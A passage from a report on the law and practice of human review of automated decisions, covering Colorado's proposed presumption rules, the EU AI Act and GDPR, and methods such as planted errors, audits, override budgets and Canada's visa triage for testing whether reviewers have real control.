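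A rejected applicant in Colorado would struggle to prove that a score had influenced an employer, so the state's Attorney General proposed a rule that presumes it did. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, contained two versions of the rule. Both applied the presumption if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output, but they differed in how an employer could rebut the presumption.

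Under the first version, an employer had to show that the output had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect or played no part at all. It could do this by proving, for example, that the manager had recorded a view before seeing the score, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County did. The second version required only that other information had played a significantly larger role, and that the manager had reviewed that information independently, understood the subject and had the authority to decide.

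The state preferred the second version in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice but objected to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The presumption would still apply to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so Crenshaw argued that the rule confused correlation with causation and punished accuracy. The same difficulty arises with the bank that refuses 98 low scorers out of 100. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone proves nothing. But a presumption can be rebutted, and the employer is much better placed than the applicant to show what the reviewer did.

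*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes a hiring example from the rules, which the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026. A manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but would fail if the manager had simply hired the person at the top of the list.

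Under the adopted rules, it also matters whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. Neither August version listed time. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence for the employer. These factors are sensible, but an employer could document a careful review that nobody carried out, so the records would need some checking against how long staff actually spent.

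If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, the Act applies, but this does not mean that the employer discriminated or that the rejection was unlawful. The employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has ten days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review, and AI "may not assist". According to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), this second reviewer must be trained, consider the available evidence, have the authority to override the decision and not simply default to the software's output. But a candidate is entitled to the review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", a term the statute does not define.

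The rules were not yet final in early December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney says enforcement is on hold because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. However, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the lawsuit challenged the state's 2024 law, which the new Act replaced. It is therefore doubtful how far the order pausing enforcement protects anyone from the new Act.

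The Act's treatment of simple rule-bound systems is also uncertain. Crenshaw asked the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility threshold, because these "exercise no discretion of their own". But a fixed threshold can leave the reviewer with no discretion either, as in Arkansas. The Colorado General Assembly made a narrower exception for spreadsheets that require manual analysis and do not use machine learning. In one of the August versions, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had based its decision on a documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average. This makes sense if the applicant would have failed the cut-off whatever the score, but it gives a reviewer no power to make an exception.

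### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act deals with human review earlier, when a system is being designed. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many of those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public benefits.

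The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong. They must be able to interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. Some of these abilities depend on the software and others on the organisation using it, so Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

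This comes close to the conditions for control but leaves gaps. "Support" could include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum for most systems. Article 14 also deals mainly with what the overseer is able to do. An employer could buy a recruitment tool with clear explanations and a working override button, then give its recruiters so many candidates to review that they never use either. The tool would probably comply with Article 14, and the employer would be answerable under Article 26 for the lack of support.

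The Act also covers fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a program that applies a statutory income limit may not count as AI. Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple. The GDPR will therefore cover many rule-bound benefits systems that the Act does not.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the GDPR remains the main European test of whether a reviewer is real or nominal.

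### One recruiter under each test

Suppose a recruiter has 240 applications for an office job. Software from an outside vendor has scored each one and recommends rejecting everyone below 60. She can overrule it, but she has 30 seconds per candidate, and neither she nor her colleagues ever disagree with it. One applicant scores 52 because of a two-year gap in his employment. He explains on the second page of his CV that he was caring for his father, but she doesn't read that far and rejects him.

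The recruiter has the authority to change the result but lacks the time to find adequate grounds for it. By the counterfactual test, she has little control over most of these rejections. The table shows how the legal tests would probably apply to them.

| Test | Likely finding | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
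| *SCHUFA* | She draws strongly on the score, so the score is itself a decision | The vendor may also have duties under Article 22 |
| British law | No meaningful human involvement | Usually lawful, with safeguards |
| California's rules | She does not properly analyse the other information | The rules apply, including duties to notify and explain |
| Colorado's rules | The presumption applies and the employer cannot rebut it | Notice, an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a human review |
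| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The software may comply, but the employer probably gives her too little support | Possible penalties; the rejections are not automatically invalid |

None of these results is certain. In the EU, the employer could argue that she never disagrees because the scores are good, but after the Uber rulings it would need evidence of what she does with each application. It would also have trouble finding an exception. An applicant who needs a job is hardly free to refuse consent. The European guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but 240 is a manageable number.

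Suppose the employer gives her ten minutes for each candidate and she reads every CV in full before deciding. In the EU and Britain, her decisions would probably no longer be solely automated, and California's rules would probably not apply. In Colorado, the presumption would still arise if she saw the scores, but the employer could use her notes to rebut it. The AI Act would still apply, because the software is high-risk however well she uses it.

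The employer might instead let the software reject the 200 lowest scorers and have her spend the two hours on the other 40, at three minutes each. She would review those 40 much more carefully than before, but the 200 rejections would be solely automated under Article 22 because she would never see them. Colorado's August proposal explicitly covered outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees.

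Spending ten minutes on each of the 240 applications would take 40 hours instead of two. An EU employer not covered by an exception may have to pay for that time to keep using the scores. A British employer can usually let the software decide and provide the safeguards instead. That may cost less than the extra 38 hours if few applicants contest their rejection.

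## Testing whether a reviewer has control, and ways to give it

An employer that gives its recruiter ten minutes per application has met one condition for control, but it still doesn't know whether she would notice a wrong score, or reject it if she did. Employers and agencies can test this, but every common measure can mislead. They also need to know whether reviewers' changes are correct, because a reviewer with full control can make decisions worse.

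### Override rates and review times

The override rate is easy to collect, since most software can record changes. But a low rate may mean that the system is good, or that reviewers are unable or afraid to disagree with it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be overturning correct results. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A manager who takes this literally may press staff to disagree more often, which they can easily do without correcting any errors.

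Changes in the override rate are more informative. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate if the rate suddenly drops. The cause may be harmless, such as a software fix, or it may be a new manager who dislikes overrides.

Review times can show that a reviewer lacks control, but not that they have it. Nobody can judge 50 insurance claims in ten seconds, but Australian aged care assessors have plenty of time and still have no power over the funding level. Average times also hide how reviewers divide their time between files. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 90 simple files and 20 minutes on each of ten difficult ones has about the same average as a colleague who spends two and a half minutes on every file, but is probably doing the better job.

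Some organisations send a person only the cases in which the software seems unsure, and technical details can affect how many cases that is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the AI model GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups with nearly the same accuracy. In each set-up, a person would check any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. This rule flagged about 11 answers (0.9%) under one set-up and 492 (41.0%) under another. Part of the gap may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since some set-ups could produce a score before the model had reached its final answer. But an agency could make the same choice without realising how much it affects the reviewers' workload.

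### Planted errors and checks on agreement

An agency can test reviewers more directly by planting fictional cases with known errors among the real ones. Suppose it plants 100 errors and reviewers correct ten. They may have missed the other 90, or noticed some and let them stand. If reviewers also record their doubts in private, and their notes mention 30 of those 90, more training in spotting errors would not help with those 30. The agency would have to find out whether the software, a supervisor or a performance target had discouraged reviewers from correcting them.

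The test only works if the planted cases go through the usual software and supervisors. A classroom exercise would show whether staff notice errors but not whether they can act on them. The test also covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought of. Staff may learn to recognise the fictional claimants because they never telephone to complain. Keeping private notes may also make staff more attentive than usual.

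Audits of real cases avoid some of these problems, but they need to include decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the system. If auditors check only the overrides, they will miss the errors that reviewers let through. Appeals also miss cases, such as the insurance refusals that nobody contested. Auditors can do better by taking a random sample of accepted outputs and having someone decide each case again without seeing the first result.

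Even then, agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same answer but human coders gave a different one. The main set-up matched the coders on 69.6% of questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all the set-ups agreed, the figure rose to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. An agency that reports accuracy only for the cases where its staff and software agree would overstate its overall accuracy in the same way.

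### When more freedom makes decisions better

The effect of review depends on how many errors reviewers notice, how many of those they correct and how many new ones they make. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. Reviewers notice 40% of the errors, which is 200, but act on only a quarter of those, so they correct 50. They also overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, creating 95 new errors, so the review adds 45 errors overall.

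| Invented scenario | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Net effect | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency bans overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reviewers act on a quarter of the errors they notice | 50 | 95 | 45 more errors | 1.45% |
| Reviewers act on 90% | 180 | 95 | 85 fewer errors | 2.75% |
| Reviewers act on 90% but overturn twice as many correct decisions | 180 | 190 | 10 more errors | 3.7% |
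| Reviewers act on 90%, but only 1% of the system's decisions are wrong | 36 | 99 | 63 more errors | 1.35% |

The second and third rows differ only in how free reviewers are to act on what they notice, and that difference turns a net harm into a net gain. Training reviewers to notice more errors would achieve less. If they noticed 80% of the errors but still acted on only a quarter of those, they would correct 100 errors, only five more than the 95 correct decisions they overturn.

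The fourth row shows the risk of giving reviewers more freedom. Making it easier for them to act on sound doubts also lets them act on mistaken hunches, as the bail judges who did worse than their tool often did. Review reduces errors if e × n × a is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the system's error rate, n the share of errors that reviewers notice, a the share of noticed errors they act on, and w the share of correct decisions they overturn. With the third row's figures, review reduces errors only if w is below about 1.9%.

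The last row shows what happens if the software improves and reviewers don't change their habits. Those habits become harmful, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly override. You could not detect this from the override rate, since 1.35% is close to the rate in the second row, where the software is much worse.

An audit of decisions that reviewers accepted would reveal errors they missed. In the second row, reviewers accept 9,855 decisions, of which 450 are wrong. A random sample of 400 accepted decisions would contain about 18 errors, give or take eight, which is enough to show that several hundred people have probably received a wrong decision.

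The net figures give every mistake equal weight, though mistakes are rarely equally serious. An agency might reasonably accept that 95 people get slightly too much help if 50 others no longer lose care they need. A ban on overrides leaves all 500 errors in place, including those obvious to everyone, even though it looks neutral in the table.

### Judging first and explaining agreement

Reviewers can form their own opinion before they see the output. Green cites research in which this improved the combined decisions of people and algorithms, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that wrong outputs have less influence on staff who have already made a judgement. The main drawback is the time it takes. At ten minutes per judgement, 10,000 cases require nearly 1,700 hours, which may be most of the time the software was meant to save. People may also defend their first opinion against a correct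 warning, as some caseworkers in Douglas County seem to have done.

An agency could ask for a first judgement in only a random 5% of cases, which would take about 83 hours. This would not protect the other 95%, but it would be a good test of control. If the first judgement differs from the output in 8% of the sample but the final decision differs in only 1%, reviewers have mostly changed their judgement to match the output. Someone can then look at those cases to find out whether the reviewers were persuaded or found disagreeing too much trouble.

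An easier change is to require reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the computer as well as when they disagree. This removes one reason Polish job counsellors rarely overruled the computer, and it leaves a record that a claimant or a court can examine. But at two minutes per explanation, 10,000 cases would take 333 hours, and reviewers might mostly paste in the same sentence.

Removing the requirement to give reasons for overrides would also make agreeing and overriding equally easy, but then nobody could learn from the reasons or easily spot a prejudiced reviewer. It may be best to ask for a short reason for every override and for a random sample of agreements, chosen only after the reviewer has decided. Some agencies also require a supervisor to approve each override, a practice that Green says researchers still need to evaluate. It could stop some bad overrides, but it again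 makes disagreeing harder than agreeing.

### A limited budget of overrides

An agency that worries about bad overrides could limit their number. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, modelled how a caseworker should use the overrides she is allowed. In each period, one place in a housing programme becomes available and two households want it. The official rule gives it to the needier household. The caseworker can give it to the other one instead, but only K times in T periods. She gains from doing so when the less needy household would benefit more from the place, which happens half the time because the model treats need and benefit as unrelated.

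The reviewer should override if today's gain is at least the value of saving the override for later. With τ periods left, including the current one, and k overrides left, that value is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), where V is the total welfare she can expect from the remaining periods. If only one period remains after this one and she has one override, the value of saving it is the expected gain from using it in that last period.

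Suppose a gain, when there is one, is equally likely to be 5, 6 or 7 extra months of stable housing. The average is 6, but half the time there is no gain, so a saved override is worth 3 months. Every possible gain is larger than 3, so she should use the override at the first opportunity. Now suppose a gain is 2 months nine times out of ten and 42 months one time in ten. The average is still 6 and a saved override is still worth 3, but she should pass up the 2-month gains and hope for a 42-month one.

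Multiplying every gain by ten wouldn't change either choice, because a saved override would also be worth ten times as much. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. How often the caseworker should override depends on whether a few cases matter far more than the rest, not on how much is at stake overall.

The evidence comes from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no formula to override, so the researchers used a simple decision tree and 34 facts about each household to work out the usual pattern of placements, and counted any placement that differed from it as an override. After a week in which more households left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send someone to a shelter when the usual pattern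 favoured transitional housing. The odds of doing so fell by 19% for a typical increase of about four households leaving.

Overrides were also more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more common in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in several later months. This would fit caseworkers spending their budgets early, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that households who wait over a weekend may arrive in a worse state. The study shows that caseworkers' decisions vary with the number of vacancies, as one would expect without any model. It did not test whether a limit on overrides improves decisions.

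A limit on overrides helps only if reviewers can tell their good overrides from their bad ones. In the third row of the invented table, reviewers make 275 overrides, of which 180 are right. If the agency allows only 150 and they drop the rest roughly at random, about 98 right ones and 52 wrong ones remain, and the net gain falls from 85 to 46. The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would achieve, but a real caseworker is unlikely to know this.

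A budget for overrides makes most sense when each override uses up something scarce, such as a bed. It is much harder to justify when overrides correct wrong calculations, because claimants who come after the budget runs out have as good a case as those who came before. Where the law gives officials discretion, a court might well treat the limit as fettering that discretion. A single fault, like the miscoding of cerebral palsy in Arkansas, could also use up the budget within days.

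### Canada's visa triage

Another option is to let software approve applications but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used such a system for visitor visas since 2018, at first for applications from China and India. In January 2022, the department extended it to all visitor visa applications from abroad (IRCC, 2022).

The software sorts applications by complexity. If an application is simple, for instance because the department has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years, the software can decide that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks for security problems and criminal records and makes the final decision. Officers assess everyone else's eligibility themselves. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), assessing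 eligibility is 87% faster for simple files. The department also sends a share of the automatic approvals to officers for full review, which is an audit of the kind described above.

In a few programmes, the software can also make the final decision to approve. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists electronic travel authorisations and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians.

The argument for this design is that a wrong refusal harms the applicant, who may miss her daughter's wedding, while a wrong approval doesn't harm the applicant but may create a problem for the country. Officers can also spend the time they save on difficult files. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's published assessment of the system. According to the assessment, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the software's analysis. That should limit automation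 bias. Officers can also reconsider eligibility after an automatic approval.

Immigration lawyers doubt that refusals are as independent of the software as this suggests. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. She argues that once the system has flagged a file as high-risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse it. The flag should have no such effect if officers really don't see the analysis, but Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* notes that an officer who knows how the software has ranked a file might be swayed. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes a two-step process meant to stop officers from refusing an application simply because a separate tool, which looks for signs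 of fraud, has flagged it.

Sorting could also affect officers who see no flag at all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications deserve refusal and the software approves 500 of the others. Then 40% of the 500 files left for officers deserve refusal, instead of 20%. An officer who gets used to refusing 40% of files may become more suspicious of a borderline one.

Applicants cannot easily find out whether any of this happened to them. A lawyer told New Canadian Media that the records they can obtain do not clearly note whether automated sorting played a role. Das and colleagues compared the official assessment, which rates the system's impact as moderate, with applicants' posts on Reddit. One applicant described waiting 270 days, and another wanted her parents with her when her baby was born. Someone else reported that a friend with C$1,500 could not get a visa for a four-hour stopover because his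 finances were insufficient. These posts suggest that "moderate" understates the impact on some people, but they do not show that the sorting caused a refusal or a delay.

The department could test the lawyers' claim by mixing a sample of refused applications with simple ones and giving the mix to other officers without telling them how the software had sorted each one. If those officers approve many more of the refused applications than officers normally do when rereading unsorted files, the sorting has probably influenced refusals.

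Software that can't refuse anyone may still leave people waiting. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that benefits agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they cannot review a case in time. The agency, which can hire more staff, would then bear the consequences of delay. But if it could later demand the money back, applicants might have debts like those of the Dutch parents.

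### Sending disputed cases to a panel

A reviewer who thinks an output is wrong could pass the case to a panel, much as Australian assessors will be able to refer some cases to a departmental delegate. A panel can include a specialist, and no single employee has to answer for the decision. The panel also sees disputes from many reviewers, so it may notice a recurring fault. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that if a system regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little care, senior staff should correct the system rather than expect caseworkers to fix each result.

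The disadvantages are that a panel adds delay and will usually decide from a file without having met the person. Much also depends on whether reviewers refer cases. Suppose that the reviewers in the third row of the table send all 275 of their proposed overrides to a panel, which accepts 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the mistaken ones. The panel corrects 162 errors and makes 19, a net gain of 143, compared with 85 when reviewers decide alone. But if the referral form is so long that reviewers refer only half of these cases, the net gain falls to about 72, which is less than the agency would have gained without the panel.

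An agency could let reviewers make small changes themselves and refer only large ones to a panel. For instance, an assessor might be able to move someone up or down by one funding level alone, but need the panel's agreement to move them by two. Most corrections would then be quick, though the people whose cases had the worst errors would wait longest.

### Evidence before adoption

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require agencies to settle these questions before they use a system. An agency would first publish a report justifying both the algorithm and the human review meant to accompany it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

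The report would begin with whether the algorithm is acceptable in principle, because Green thinks governments should ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm is. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how much trust the algorithm deserves. The level of trust depends on rigorous tests, openness about the algorithm's code and data, and how much harm an error would do.

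| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm deserves little trust** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm deserves trust** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If an agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it would also need evidence that they decide better together. Green suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with the staff who would use the system, and continued monitoring once the agency introduces it. Until an agency has such evidence, he would assume that human oversight doesn't work.

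For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do with new regulations.

The proposal holds the leaders who choose a system responsible for it, rather than the employee who later misses a mistake. It would also have exposed the gap in the consultants' review of the data behind Australia's home care algorithm.

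Canada already requires part of this. Its departments complete a standard impact assessment for automated decisions, and the visa system had an outside technical review. But Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, and that the outside reviewers mainly examined the statistical model rather than how officers make decisions. British and European rules leave a similar gap. Yorke analysed 37 official documents on how public bodies should check AI and found that they call for testing and oversight but often let organisations choose the measures and decide what result is good enough.

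Green's experiments would be slow and expensive, and small agencies might struggle to run them. Laboratory volunteers have no caseload and no manager to fear, so a good result may not hold in a busy office. A pilot in one office, with planted errors and an audit of cases where reviewers agreed with the system, would be more realistic. The agency would also have to repeat the measurements after major changes to the system, since reviewers who improve a poor system's decisions can worsen those of a better one.

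Public approval does not guarantee a fair system either, since Arkansas readopted its care formula after public hearings. But officials who could not explain that formula would have struggled to write the report that Green proposes.
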